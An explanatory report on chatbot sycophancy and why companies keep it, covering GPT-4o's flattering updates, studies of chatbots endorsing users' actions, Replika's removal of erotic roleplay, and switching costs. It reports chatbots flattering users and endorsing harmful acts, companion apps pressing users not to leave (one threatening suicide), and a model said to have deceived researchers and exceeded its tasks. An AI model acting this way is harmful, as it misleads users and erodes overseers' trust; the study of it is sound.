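That version, called GG, was also too flattering. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that the last couple of updates had made ChatGPT sycophantic and annoying, and GG was one of them. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) noted that GPT-4o's late-March update, which was probably GG, had reached second place on LM Arena, a public ranking in which people choose between two models' answers. According to The New York Times, OpenAI did not go back further because it would have lost GG's improvements in math, science and coding. Removing the remaining flattery while keeping those improvements would take new training, which costs more than restoring an old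 version.

### Later safety work and its effect on usage

OpenAI promised to treat problems with a model's behavior as grounds for blocking a release, even when A/B test results looked good. It also said it would add sycophancy tests and give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

Meanwhile, GG remained the default. The New York Times found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT in 2025. Nine were hospitalized and three died, and several families have sued. Reporters gathered these cases one by one, so they cannot use them to estimate how often such crises happen or how many would have happened without the chatbot. OpenAI could not have estimated either number at the time, because it was not yet searching conversations for signs of distress.

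In August OpenAI replaced its default model with GPT-5, which validated users less and pushed back against delusional thinking. Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that advises parents, worked with a team of Stanford psychiatrists to compare the two models. The team found that GPT-5 was better at recognizing mental health problems but could not detect harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation. Researchers at MIT also found a significant improvement, although GPT-5 still responded poorly when people described feeling addicted to chatbots.

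Some users found the new model cold. In October, Turley declared a "Code Orange" in a message to all staff, writing that OpenAI faced its greatest competitive pressure yet and that the safer chatbot was not connecting with users. An attached memo set a goal of increasing daily users 5 percent by the end of the year. That month, Altman wrote that OpenAI had mitigated the serious mental health problems, and the company prepared to let adults have erotic conversations with ChatGPT. OpenAI also let users choose the chatbot's personality, with a "friendly" one among the options.

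Turley's message is evidence that managers thought the fix had reduced usage, but it does not show by how much. The 5 percent was a target, and Google's competing chatbot was improving at the same time. Still, the contrast with April fits the idea that delay makes a fix harder for the company. OpenAI withdrew HH after a few days, and users were relieved. GPT-5 replaced GG after GG had been the default for most of the time since March, and some users felt they had lost a friend. GPT-5 differed from GG in many other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI kept GPT-4o available to some users until its planned retirement in February 2026.

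### How often chatbots take the user's side

HH's flattery was easy to notice. Myra Cheng, a computer scientist at Stanford University, and colleagues studied a less obvious kind in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, whose final version appeared in Science in March 2026. They measured how often chatbots endorse what a user has done or plans to do. By this measure, a chatbot can flatter users even while contradicting them, as when someone says "I think I did something wrong" and it replies that they did what was right for them.

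The researchers tested 11 models, including GPT-4o and versions of Claude and Gemini, and report that the models affirmed users' actions 49 percent more often than people did. That figure appears to be a gap in percentage points. On general requests for advice, people endorsed the asker's action in 39 percent of cases and the models in about 87 percent, more than twice as often. Individual models ranged from 38 to 55 points above the human rate, according to The Decoder. The rates exclude answers that took no clear side.

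Cheng and colleagues also used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. They chose only posts where the community had judged the poster to be in the wrong. The models sided with the poster 51 percent of the time. In a third set of 6,560 statements about harmful acts, such as forging a supervisor's signature, the models endorsed the act 47 percent of the time.

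The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In the most realistic one, 800 people each recalled a conflict from their own lives and discussed it with a chatbot over eight exchanges. Each was randomly assigned a chatbot that either endorsed their actions about as often as leading commercial models do or disapproved of them. Those with the endorsing chatbot rated themselves 25 percent more in the right and were 10 percent less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects were larger in the other two experiments, which used invented conflicts.

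People still preferred the flattering chatbot. Across the experiments, they rated its answers 9 to 15 percent higher in quality and trusted it more. They were also 13 percent more likely to say they would return to it with similar questions. Many described it as "objective" or "fair", so they may have valued it for balanced judgment that it did not give.

Giving the chatbot a colder, more machine-like tone or telling users that its advice comes from an AI would probably do little. Neither change weakened flattery's effect on people's judgment, even though people trusted advice labeled as AI less than advice they believed came from a person. A company would have to change what the chatbot tells people about their conduct, which is also what makes them want to come back.

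The 13 percent figure needs some caution because participants only stated an intention after a single conversation, and nobody tracked whether they returned. The comparison chatbot disapproved of participants rather than staying neutral, because the researchers found that people often took neutral answers as approval. Part of the gap may therefore come from dislike of criticism, and a chatbot that helped users see both sides might lose fewer of them.

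### How people rate conversations that could harm them

Sharma and colleagues graded real users' conversations with Claude for the risk of distorting the users' beliefs, values or actions. Anthropic estimates that severe cases occur in about one conversation in 1,300 for beliefs, one in 2,100 for values and one in 6,000 for actions. Beliefs were most commonly distorted through flattering agreement, as when Claude answered a speculative theory with "CONFIRMED".

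To find out whether users liked such conversations, Sharma and colleagues applied the same grading to more than 500,000 exchanges that users had rated with a thumbs up or down. For all three kinds of risk, conversations graded moderate or severe got a higher share of thumbs up than average. A company that trained directly on these ratings could reinforce the behavior.

Approval ratings fell below average when the conversation contained signs that the person had already acted. Some people had sent a partner or relative a message that Claude wrote, then came back to say that they regretted it instantly or that "it wasn't me". A company could therefore learn more by asking people about advice again after they have had time to follow it.

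But later ratings would miss some harmful conversations, because people who had adopted a false belief and appeared to have acted on it still gave above-average ratings. Someone convinced that a neighbor is spying on them, for example, has no reason to regret a conversation that supported that belief.

These ratings are limited evidence of what people prefer. Few users press the rating buttons, and those who do may be unusually pleased or annoyed. Each rating also covers a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same person would have rated it if the chatbot had been more careful.

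The researchers then tested whether training would pass this preference on to a model. They wrote 360 artificial prompts designed to draw disempowering answers from Claude, generated 32 answers to each, and picked the best ones using a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favor helpful, honest and harmless answers. This selection barely changed the share of disempowering answers. User approval, then, does not have to make a chatbot worse if the developer combines it with other goals. But the reward model did not correct the problem either, so a developer that wants fewer disempowering answers has to aim for that specifically.

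### Whether return visits can measure usefulness

OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025) describes a different measure of success from social media's. The company wrote that it cares less about time spent or clicks than about whether people do what they came for, and that spending less time is often a sign that ChatGPT worked. It also tracks whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, because that shows ChatGPT is "useful enough to come ...".

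Counting return visits is better than counting minutes, because a chatbot that settles a question in one minute instead of ten loses minutes but may gain return visits. But OpenAI already knew that counting return visits could favor a flattering model, since HH had won on daily returns only four months earlier.

Suppose 1,000 people get a candid chatbot and 500 return the next day, all with a new task. Another 1,000 get a flattering one, and the next day 460 return with a new task and 60 return to hear again that a friend who criticized them was wrong. The flattering chatbot has higher retention, 52 percent compared with 50, but 8 percent fewer people return to it with a new task.

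Measuring over a longer period reveals only some of the harm. A user who lost money on bad advice may have left after six months, which would lower monthly retention, but one who still believes the advice, or no longer feels able to decide anything alone, stays and is counted as a success.

OpenAI argues that its goals match its users', because people ChatGPT really helps will subscribe for a long time. That is probably true of most subscribers, but people who are dependent on ChatGPT may do the same.

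Retention data doesn't show whether people come back to a chatbot for help or because they cannot stop, so a company would need other information to tell the difference. It could offer a random group of users a limit that they set in advance, as Allcott and colleagues did in "Digital Addiction", and see how many accept. It could ask people a month later whether they were glad they had followed the chatbot's advice, or check how often they return with the same worry. OpenAI said it was improving how it measures long-term usefulness, but it did not describe a method. Two months later, the target in the memo attached to Turley's message was daily users, a number that rises in either case.

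### The "code red" memo

In December 2025, Altman declared a "code red" in a memo to staff as Google gained ground. *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* (Schechner, Jin and Hagey, 2025) reports that the memo told employees to pause side projects, such as the video generator Sora, for eight weeks and improve ChatGPT through "better use of user signals". These signals include the kind of one-click feedback that OpenAI had added to training in the April update. *Details Emerge on Sam Altman’s Panic Sweats* (Tangermann) adds that Altman wanted OpenAI's models at the top of rankings such as LM Arena.

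Schechner and colleagues report that training on user signals had significantly increased the number of daily users, and that Altman believed OpenAI had dealt with the worst effects and could now get the benefits. If so, the company had learned that the method was valuable but could cause serious harm. A company in that position has a strong reason to look for a safer version of the method before it considers giving it up.

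The memo does not prove that OpenAI intended to make ChatGPT more flattering. User signals also reveal mistakes, and OpenAI had said in May that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. OpenAI also used the memo to delay its advertising plans, Fortune (2025) reported, which it probably would not have done if its only aim were to sell more of its users' time. Using more signals was safe only if the new sycophancy tests could detect the kind of flattery that the A/B test had missed in April.

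### Pressures against flattery

The April complaints show that people dislike some kinds of flattery. When a chatbot praises soggy cereal, the company behind it loses credibility, and screenshots show the answer to people who would not otherwise have seen it. But complaints work best against flattery that users recognize. GG drew far less protest than HH, and many of Cheng and colleagues' participants thought the flattering chatbot was being fair. Public ridicule may therefore push a company toward subtler flattery instead of candor.

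Professional users have better reasons to want candor. A programmer whose assistant approves faulty code has to fix it later, and an employer can compare several assistants on the same work. This market has become more important to OpenAI. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Misses Its Own User and Sales Goals, WSJ Reports* (2026) reports that the company missed several monthly sales targets after Anthropic gained business among programmers and large companies. ChatGPT had also failed to reach a billion weekly users by the end of 2025. CTech's *Code red* describes a plan to shift OpenAI's focus toward programmers and business customers.

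Such customers give a company a reason to stop its model from agreeing with false statements about code or contracts. They care less whether it tells someone that a quarrel was entirely the other person's fault. A company can give its coding assistant and its consumer chatbot different instructions and personalities, so it can make the coding assistant stricter without changing the chatbot.

In its 2026 assessment of Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic found sycophancy "markedly improved" over Sonnet 4.6, but also found slightly more "wet blanket" answers, which are too discouraging or moralizing. A company that measures only sycophancy could miss this side effect, and users who tire of being lectured may leave for a more flattering chatbot.

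However, Wizwand's public leaderboard *Sycophancy detection on SYCON-Bench raw n=100* lists sycophancy rates from April 2026 of 68 percent for Google's Gemini 3 Flash and 53 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5.2, compared with 34 percent for the much older GPT-4o. The test had only 100 items, and OpenAI has released newer models since, so the ranking is weak evidence about OpenAI's current models. It does suggest that newer models are not automatically less sycophantic, and that whether they appear so may depend on the test.

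Flattery can also be common on particular subjects even when the average rate is low. Willison (2026) quotes an Anthropic study of people who asked Claude for personal guidance, in which an automatic classifier found sycophancy in 9 percent of conversations. The rate was 25 percent when people asked about relationships and 38 percent when they asked about spirituality. Users have few ways to check answers on these subjects, and few employers buy chatbots for such conversations.

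## When the fix hurts attached users: Replika and GPT-4o

When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with the less flattering GPT-5 in August 2025, some users grieved as if a friend had died. *Withdrawal harm* is the distress a company causes by removing something users are attached to, as distinct from the harm a behavior does while it stays in the product. Suppose a companion chatbot agrees with a lonely man that his sister is plotting against him. He may break with his sister if the chatbot keeps agreeing, but if the company corrects it, he may feel that his only friend has turned on him.

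Removing a harmful chatbot behavior can hurt different people than leaving it in place does. Many users who would grieve for a chatbot have never been harmed by it, and the people it harms include relatives who have never used it. The harm from removal also comes all at once, on a date the company chose, so users know whom to blame. The harm from leaving the behavior in place builds up over months and is harder to trace, so the company is likely to hear much less about it.

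### Replika's removal of erotic roleplay

In early February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered Luka, the American company that makes the companion app Replika, to stop processing Italian users' data. *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) reports that the regulator cited minors' access to sexual content. Luka had 20 days to comply or risk a fine of up to €20 million or 4 percent of its worldwide turnover.

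Luka tightened its age checks, but it also removed erotic roleplay for all users worldwide, without warning. The feature was part of a paid subscription, and roughly half of Replika's users had a romantic relationship with their companion. Companions that used to flirt now replied "let's change the subject". On Reddit, users described heartbreak and sexual rejection, and moderators posted links to suicide hotlines. On March 24, Luka let users go back to the old version, but only if they had joined before February 1.

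In May 2025, the Italian authority announced that it had fined Luka €5 million. It found that in February 2023 the company had identified no legal basis for using people's data, had an inadequate privacy policy and did not check ages, although it claimed to exclude minors. It also found that the age checks Luka had added since were still deficient. An appeal was pending at the time. The legal provisions listed in the European Data Protection Board's summary all concern data protection, and the authority did not find that erotic roleplay harms consenting adults. Luka's fix was therefore broader than the problem the regulator identified. Effective age checks could have protected children without taking anything from most of the adults who grieved.

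De Freitas and colleagues ran five studies of such losses. In the first, 101 Replika users recruited on Reddit rated their companion as closer than a close friend, and only a close family member ranked higher. In the second, the survey of expected grief, 120 participants rated how much they expected to mourn at 64 out of 100 for losing Replika and 75 for losing a pet.

For the third study, the researchers analyzed 12,793 Reddit posts from January and February 2023. After the change, negative posts rose from 23 to 141 a day, and from about a quarter of all posts to more than a third. Posts mentioning mental health problems rose from 4 to 63, and posts mentioning refunds from 3 to 321. No similar shift occurred at the same time in 2022 or after another Replika update, so the removal is the likely cause. The mental health count is rough, though. When the researchers read 100 posts related to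 serious problems such as depression, only 34 explicitly described a mental health struggle.

The last two studies were experiments with hypothetical updates. In one, 320 users of companion apps imagined an update that either changed nothing or made their companion cold and uninterested. The cold update raised expected mourning from 8 to 51 points out of 100. When users could go back to the original, expected mourning after the cold update was 39. In the other experiment, with 302 users, even an improvement in the companion's language skills raised expected mourning slightly, from 14 to 21. Some withdrawal harm may therefore follow any noticeable change, including one users consider an upgrade.

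### GPT-4o's withdrawal and return

OpenAI launched GPT-5 on August 7, 2025, and removed most users' access to GPT-4o without warning. Three days later, Sam Altman said the older model would return, as Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* recounts. Altman wrote that people's attachment to particular models felt "different and stronger" than their attachment to earlier technology. He also said it was a mistake to suddenly withdraw models that people depended on in their work.

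OpenAI brought GPT-4o back only for paying users. This helped subscribers who missed it and also gave attached free users a reason to subscribe, so OpenAI had both a compassionate and a financial reason to restore it.

Users protested on X under the hashtag #Keep4o. Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, collected 1,482 of these posts in English from August 6 to 14. Two researchers read every post, developed ten categories from them, and then each categorized the whole set, with high agreement. About 27 percent of posts expressed attachment to the model, 13 percent described relying on it for work, and 6.3 percent did both.

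Most posts fit none of the ten categories. Among the roughly 500 that expressed attachment or reliance, four in five expressed attachment. Nearly half of the posts about work also expressed attachment. One user described GPT-4o as a partner in a creative business and its sudden loss as a huge blow. People also objected to having no say, and Lai found that posts describing a loss of choice tended to use the language of rights. The posts came from only 381 accounts, an average of almost four each, and people may exaggerate grief when they are campaigning. The posts show what the protesters cared about but not how many ChatGPT users felt the same way.

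*Lessons From an App Update* covered a single companion app. *Identity Continuity in Long-Term Embodied AI Relationships* (2026) reports that De Freitas and colleagues have since studied the GPT-5 launch as a second natural experiment, and that some users experienced such updates as the loss of a relationship.

### Preparing the final retirement

OpenAI spent the next six months making GPT-4o easier to give up. OpenAI (2026) said that subscribers had wanted more time to move their work and had preferred the model's warmth. The company used this feedback to improve the personality of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. It also let users choose a base style, such as "Friendly", and adjust how warm and enthusiastic ChatGPT sounded. Users could then keep some of what they liked about GPT-4o without the model itself.

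On January 29, 2026, OpenAI announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13. It said it was retiring the model because its successors were better and only 0.1 percent of users still chose GPT-4o each day. OpenAI did not cite harm as a reason, but retiring the model also removed any harmful behavior that remained in it.

The 0.1 percent figure makes the group look smaller than it was. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*, estimated it at 100,000 people, assuming 100 million daily users. If OpenAI meant 0.1 percent of its roughly 800 million weekly users, the group would be about 800,000 people. The percentage also seems to count free users, who could not choose GPT-4o. If one user in twenty paid, 0.1 percent of all users would be 2 percent of paying users.

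These remaining users were probably among the most attached. They sent thousands of messages to a live podcast with Altman. Some tried to use GPT-4o to train their own copies of it while developers could still access it through OpenAI's API. Others said the new models' added safeguards discouraged the kind of relationship they had had with GPT-4o. A psychologist told Quiroz-Gutierrez that some users could grieve the model as they would a friend.

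Business and education customers could use GPT-4o in their custom chatbots until April 3, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. Individual subscribers, who were more likely to be attached, got two weeks' notice. OpenAI then retired GPT-5.1, one of the warmer successors, on March 11, so users who had moved to it from GPT-4o in February lost a second model within a month.

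Luka and OpenAI had different reasons to listen to attached users. Eom, Renner and Chinn (2026) argue in *Intimacy as Service, Harm as Externality* that a company whose app sells relationships has an incentive to preserve them, whereas a company with a general-purpose assistant may end one as a side effect of other priorities. The outcomes fit this account. Luka restored the old companion for its established customers, while OpenAI brought GPT-4o back for six months and then removed it once few people used it.

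### What makes a removal hurt more

*Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) compared 30 changes on 19 platforms between February 2023 and May 2026. Safety or compliance was a reason for half of them. In 20 cases the company did not tell users enough beforehand, and in 22 it offered no practical help, such as a way to export chats or keep using the old model.

For 19 of the changes, the researchers had enough Reddit posts to compare the two weeks after the change with the trend over the previous 90 days. They ran automated classifiers on about 7 million posts and comments and used three unrelated forums to adjust for wider shifts in mood. On average, the odds of a post expressing anxiety rose by 10 percent after a change, stress by 6 percent and suicidal thoughts by about 11 percent, though the last estimate is uncertain.

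The type of feature the company removed mattered most. When it took away something that sustained the relationship, such as a model or a type of roleplay, the odds of suicidal expression rose 46 percent more than after other changes. When the company offered no practical help, the odds of a post expressing loneliness at first rose 49 percent more than after changes where it did help, then fell by 3.8 percent a day relative to those changes. At that rate, the difference would disappear in about ten days. The study found no clear sign that suicidal expression faded in the same way.

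These results describe forums rather than individuals, so distress may seem to fade because unhappy people stop posting. The researchers included only changes that had provoked a documented backlash, except for cases where users lost access completely. The average therefore probably overstates the effect of an ordinary update.

Evidence on advance warning is mixed. Changes without adequate notice did not produce clearly larger immediate reactions. But Do and colleagues cite an experiment in which warning people before ending an immersive AI conversation reduced their sense of loss, especially among the more attached. Even after the companion app Soulmate gave about a week's notice that it would close, many of the 58 users in one study described the closure as a death.

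### Companions that discourage users from leaving

Some companion apps try to manipulate users into staying when they say goodbye. For *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) had GPT-4o play a user who chatted for four exchanges and then said goodbye, 200 times on each of six popular apps. Across five of the apps, 37 percent of replies to the goodbye were manipulative, ranging from 13.5 percent on Chai to 59 percent on PolyBuzz. The sixth app, a wellness service called Flourish, gave no manipulative replies.

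The researchers then tested five of the appeals on 1,161 adults, who chatted with a companion for 15 minutes, said goodbye and received a randomly chosen reply. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read one of these replies and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app.

| Companion's reply to a goodbye | Share of manipulative replies | Average time people stayed | Intention to quit the app (0–100) |
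|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral goodbye | – | 16 seconds | 46 |
| The user is leaving too soon | 34% | 43 seconds | 48 |
| The companion needs the user | 21% | 42 seconds | 70 |
| The user owes it an answer | 20% | 55 seconds | 60 |
| It has one more thing to say | 16% | 98 seconds | 43 |
| It grabs the user's arm | 13% | 63 seconds | 74 |

The shares add up to more than 100 percent because some replies used several appeals. The remaining type, which ignored the goodbye, made up 3 percent.

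People stayed out of curiosity or anger rather than enjoyment. The "one more thing" reply made them curious, and the pushier replies made some angry enough to answer. Among 250 people who kept writing after a manipulative reply, three quarters repeated that they wanted to leave. People who read the most effective appeal were not measurably more likely than others to say they would quit, complain or hold the company liable. Market pressure may therefore eliminate the crude appeals but leave the most effective one.

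The participants had only just met the chatbot, so these experiments cannot show how such replies affect someone who is already attached. For *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 people who had been in a romantic relationship with an AI companion when they were between 18 and 25. Their companions coaxed them to keep talking and claimed to need their care. One threatened suicide when the user suggested ending the relationship. The study is too small to show how common this behavior is.

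Removing manipulative goodbyes should do attached users little harm, since the companion would otherwise stay the same. Keeping them could make a later shutdown worse, because a user who has often read that the companion cannot live without them may feel guilty as well as bereaved. A company that encouraged this attachment also has a weaker case for citing it as a reason not to change the product.

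### Should a company keep a harmful behavior to spare attached users?

GPT-4o's defenders often pointed to their own distress. As a general case for keeping a harmful behavior, their argument needs four premises:

1. Some users are attached to a model or feature that behaves harmfully.
2. Removing it will distress them.
3. Their distress will be worse than the harm the behavior does if it stays.
4. The company has no way to remove it that hurts much less.

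The evidence from Replika and GPT-4o supports the first two, though people may be attached to a model's warmth and not to its harmful behavior. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, a colder tone did not weaken the effect of flattery, so a company can try to keep the warmth while stopping the chatbot from endorsing delusions.

The third premise compares a single shock with a continuing harm. Suppose a flattering companion has 100,000 attached users, and removing it would cause each of them four weeks of distress, or 400,000 weeks in total. Keeping it would cause 20,000 weeks of distress a month among users and their families. After 20 months, keeping it would have caused as much distress as removing it, and the distress from keeping it would continue to add up.

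Delay makes the comparison worse if attachment spreads. If another 5,000 people become attached each month and the company acts after a year, the removal hurts 160,000 people. The delay then causes 240,000 weeks of distress and the removal causes 640,000, for a total of 880,000. These numbers are invented, and no number of weeks of distress is equivalent to a death. But the premise can hold only if the continuing harm is small or would soon end on its own.

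The fourth premise is the weakest, because companies can withdraw a product gradually. Suppose the company in the same example closes the companion to new users, gives three months' notice and offers a warm successor, and this halves the distress of removal. The total falls to 260,000 weeks, compared with 400,000 for immediate removal. A year-long transition would bring the total to 440,000, which is worse than immediate removal. Withdrawal harm can therefore justify a transition of several months, but it is a poor reason to keep the behavior indefinitely.

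Luka let only people who had joined Replika before February 1 recover the old companion, so nobody who joined later could become attached to it. New attachments to GPT-4o could form until it was retired, because OpenAI kept it available to subscribers in general.

Shutting a model down slowly is harder to defend when its behavior is dangerous. Platformer proposed that companies give at least several months' notice before shutting off a model, except where there is a risk of catastrophic harm. That exception would probably not have covered GPT-4o, yet six more months could have been disastrous for someone whose delusions it was encouraging. A company can act faster if it addresses only the dangerous behavior, as OpenAI did when it sent sensitive conversations to safer models. But even a narrow fix causes some withdrawal harm. Some users complained that the switch interrupted conversations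 with the model they preferred.

A better argument for keeping the behavior is that adults may choose it. If someone knows that a companion flatters them and wants it anyway, others might respect that choice as they respect a decision to smoke. This argument fits Replika well, because the regulator was concerned about children, and adults had paid for the feature knowing what it was. It fits flattery less well, because many people in Cheng and colleagues' experiments thought the flattering chatbot was objective, so they could not have knowingly accepted the risk. Paying for GPT-4o also did not show that a user understood that risk.

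Companies could seek better-informed consent by explaining the behavior, letting users decide in advance how much access they want, and excluding people who show signs of a crisis. The long-term companion users whom Eom and colleagues interviewed seem open to such conditions, since they rejected both a ban and an absence of rules. But users cannot consent on behalf of other people affected by the behavior, such as the sister whom a chatbot has accused of plotting.

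### Fixing a model before anyone is attached

OpenAI avoided the harm of taking a model away from attached users when it cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra before its planned October 2026 release. Ray (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* that the company confirmed the decision in late September, saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, cites The Wall Street Journal's account that the model tried to deceive researchers and acted beyond its assigned tasks in internal tests.

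Nobody outside OpenAI had used GPT-6.1 Astra, so no users would grieve for it, cancel their subscriptions or start a hashtag campaign. The company still gave up a model that was supposed to be much better than GPT-6 Astra at working without human help and might have won customers from rivals. But people could keep using GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had released earlier that month.

The comparison with GPT-4o has limits. Deception and unauthorized actions alarm business customers, while flattery may not, so OpenAI might have withdrawn GPT-6.1 Astra even after release. A company also has to find a problem in testing to stop a model in time. Deception can appear in a single test session, but attachment takes weeks of use to develop. By the time a company can measure it, some users already stand to lose something from a fix.

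## How hard it is to leave an AI product

A user who dislikes how one chatbot behaves can open a rival's website and type the same question there. If enough users did this, the company would lose money by keeping a harmful behavior. The number who switch depends on what they would have to give up and whether they want to leave.

People stay on social networks because their friends are there. That is why the students whom Bursztyn and colleagues surveyed wanted money to quit TikTok on their own but would have paid to have everyone quit. A chatbot user can leave without needing anyone else to leave too. Tom Grant of the analytics firm Apptopia told Fortune that the chatbot market could end up like streaming, with a few major services and some smaller specialized ones.

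A chatbot can be hard to leave because of what it has stored about its users. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026) argues that lasting advantage in digital services increasingly comes from understanding individuals over time. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) predicts that AI agents will remove lock-in that comes only from the effort of switching, because the agents can do that work. Lock-in would remain where a company holds a history of interactions that users cannot export.

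### What users can take with them

| What may hold a user | What can move today | What stays behind or needs redoing |
|---|---|---|
| Stored memory | A written list of facts and preferences | Whatever the old chatbot omits or the new one doesn't keep |
| Chat history | Full transcripts, but only to some chatbots | Past conversations, in a move between ChatGPT and Claude |
| Custom settings | Instructions and saved procedures | Little, though some need manual copying |
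| Connected accounts and agents | Much of the setup | Sign-ins, permissions and automatic steps |
| Workplace integration | Whatever the employer allows | Links to colleagues' work and company systems |
| Familiarity with a model's manner | A description of the preferred tone | The model itself |

The simplest tools for switching chatbots transfer stored memory. Claude's import screen supplies a prompt that users paste into their old chatbot to request a list of everything it has stored about them. They then paste the answer into Claude, which saves the main facts as separate entries. Gemini's tool works in much the same way, and 9to5Mac points out that the prompt could be used to move between any two chatbots with memory.

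Anthropic's *Switch to Claude without starting over* promises to import "what matters in under a minute". The copying may well be that quick, but Anthropic's *Import and export your memory from Claude* warns that imports are experimental and sometimes fail. It also says that Claude's memory focuses on work and may not keep unrelated personal details. While a programmer would hardly notice, someone who had spent months talking to ChatGPT about a divorce might find that Claude remembered his preferred report format but nothing about the divorce. He would also have no easy way to check that the list of memories ChatGPT produced for the import was complete.

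The Taiwanese magazine BusinessNext (2026) found in September that people could transfer memory, preferences and saved procedures between ChatGPT and Claude, but not full conversations. To get conversations out of Claude, a user has to request an export on a computer, open the file that arrives by email, and follow a link inside it to download another file, which then has to be unzipped. The magazine then recommends having Claude summarize the conversations for ChatGPT.

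Gemini's import tool accepts chat transcripts from other AI products, in files of up to 5 gigabytes, and lets people continue their old conversations. Google product manager Maryam Sanglaji called the process "fast, easy and secure" in the announcement, *Make the switch* (2026). At launch, however, the tool excluded business accounts, users under 18, and everyone in the European Economic Area, Britain and Switzerland. Google also uses imported chats to train its models, according to its *Import from other AI platforms to Gemini Apps*.

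People may not want to hand all their old conversations to a new company. *How to Divorce Your Chatbot* (Tech and Social Cohesion, 2026) describes a free tool from the Center for Democracy and Technology that flags sensitive chats in an exported file so the user can remove them first. The tool runs on the user's own computer but requires installing the programming language Python, which will put off most people. *A turning point for AI portability* (2026), from DTI, a group that promotes data transfers, reports that downloads are common but direct transfers between companies remain rare. DTI has proposed a common format for chat histories.

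The companies' claim that switching is easy therefore holds for a list of facts and preferences, but much less for years of conversation. In the interview study *One Is Not Enough* (2026), one participant stayed with Gemini for hobbies because retraining another model would take too much effort. "Gemini knows I'm crazy about birds," the participant said. An import tool could transfer that fact, but the new model might still talk about birds in a way the user didn't enjoy.

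### How many people use several chatbots

Many people already use more than one AI assistant. Zou (2026), in *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market*, surveyed 1,999 American AI users in June. Four in five had tried a second assistant, and about 43 percent used different main assistants for different kinds of task. ChatGPT was the main assistant overall for 58 percent, Gemini for 25 percent and Claude for 7 percent. For coding, though, Claude's share was 33 percent, close to ChatGPT's 39 percent.

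A smaller survey suggests that using several chatbots is even more common. In *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), 170 users reported using an average of 2.8 chatbots, and only 17.6 percent used just one. The paper infers that switching costs are low. But among its 45 Claude users, those who used more chatbots were less satisfied with Claude, so some may have been looking for a replacement without having found one.

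A person who uses several chatbots may still be unable to give up one of them. A man who codes with Claude and confides in ChatGPT every night would count among Zou's 43 percent, yet he could easily replace Claude and still be unable to leave ChatGPT.

Habit keeps some people with an AI assistant even when they think switching would be easy. In Zou's survey, people who mainly used Gemini were the most likely to say switching would be easy, yet they were the least likely to divide their tasks among assistants. 38 percent did, compared with 51 percent of people who mainly used Claude. These are people's own explanations for their behavior, and Zou recruited them through an online panel, so they may be more willing than most to try new software.

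### What market shares show

ChatGPT's lead has shrunk quickly. According to Apptopia data reported by Fortune (2026), ChatGPT's share of the chatbot app market fell from 69.1 percent in January 2025 to 45.3 percent a year later, while Gemini's rose from 14.7 to 25.2 percent. Web traffic also shifted toward Gemini, whose share more than tripled over twelve months to 26.7 percent, according to Similarweb figures in The Decoder's *ChatGPT's web traffic share dropped from 78% to 54% in one year*.

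These figures show that users are willing to try rivals, but they are weaker evidence that users are leaving ChatGPT. Tech Newsday's *ChatGPT falls below 50% market share, Gemini and Claude gain ground* (2026) reports that ChatGPT still had more than 1.1 billion monthly users in May 2026. The data firm Sensor Tower put its share at 46.4 percent that month, apparently counting a person once for each assistant they use. On such a count, if 100 people use only ChatGPT and 50 of them add Gemini, ChatGPT's share falls from 100 to 67 percent even though nobody has left.

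Cancellations would be better evidence because they directly reduce the company's revenue. There are few reliable public figures on how often chatbot subscribers cancel. Zou found that 32 percent of ChatGPT's users had a paid plan, including plans from an employer or school, but a single survey cannot show how long people keep their plans.

### The boycott of ChatGPT

The clearest case of many users leaving at once involved military contracts rather than how a chatbot treated its users. On February 27, 2026, Anthropic lost its Pentagon contract after refusing to loosen safeguards on military use of Claude (Axios, *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga*, 2026). Within hours, OpenAI agreed to supply models for the military's classified networks. A campaign called QuitGPT urged people to leave ChatGPT.

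The next day, a Saturday, Americans deleted the ChatGPT app about four times as often as they had the day before. Tech Newsday's *QuitGPT* (2026) reports the increase as 295 percent, from Sensor Tower data, against a typical daily change of 9 percent. Both percentages are changes in the number of deletions. IBTimes UK's *ChatGPT Users Revolt* wrongly describes the 9 percent as the app's "average daily churn"; an app that lost 9 percent of its users every day would lose almost half of them in a week.

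Tom's Guide's *QuitGPT is going viral* reported the campaign's claim that 700,000 people had committed to the boycott. Even if all of them left, they would equal less than 0.1 percent of ChatGPT's monthly users in May. Their leaving would affect revenue more if most had been subscribers, but people who pledge to boycott may not cancel, and deleting a free app doesn't reduce OpenAI's subscription income.

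Rivals responded by making it easier to switch. On March 2, Anthropic opened its memory import tool to free users, according to MacRumors' *Anthropic Adds Free Memory Feature and Import Tool to Lure ChatGPT Users* (2026). Google announced its version later that month and was still promoting it in November. Companies have good reason to build import tools when a competitor's users want to leave, but they don't have the same incentive to make it as convenient for their own users to export their data.

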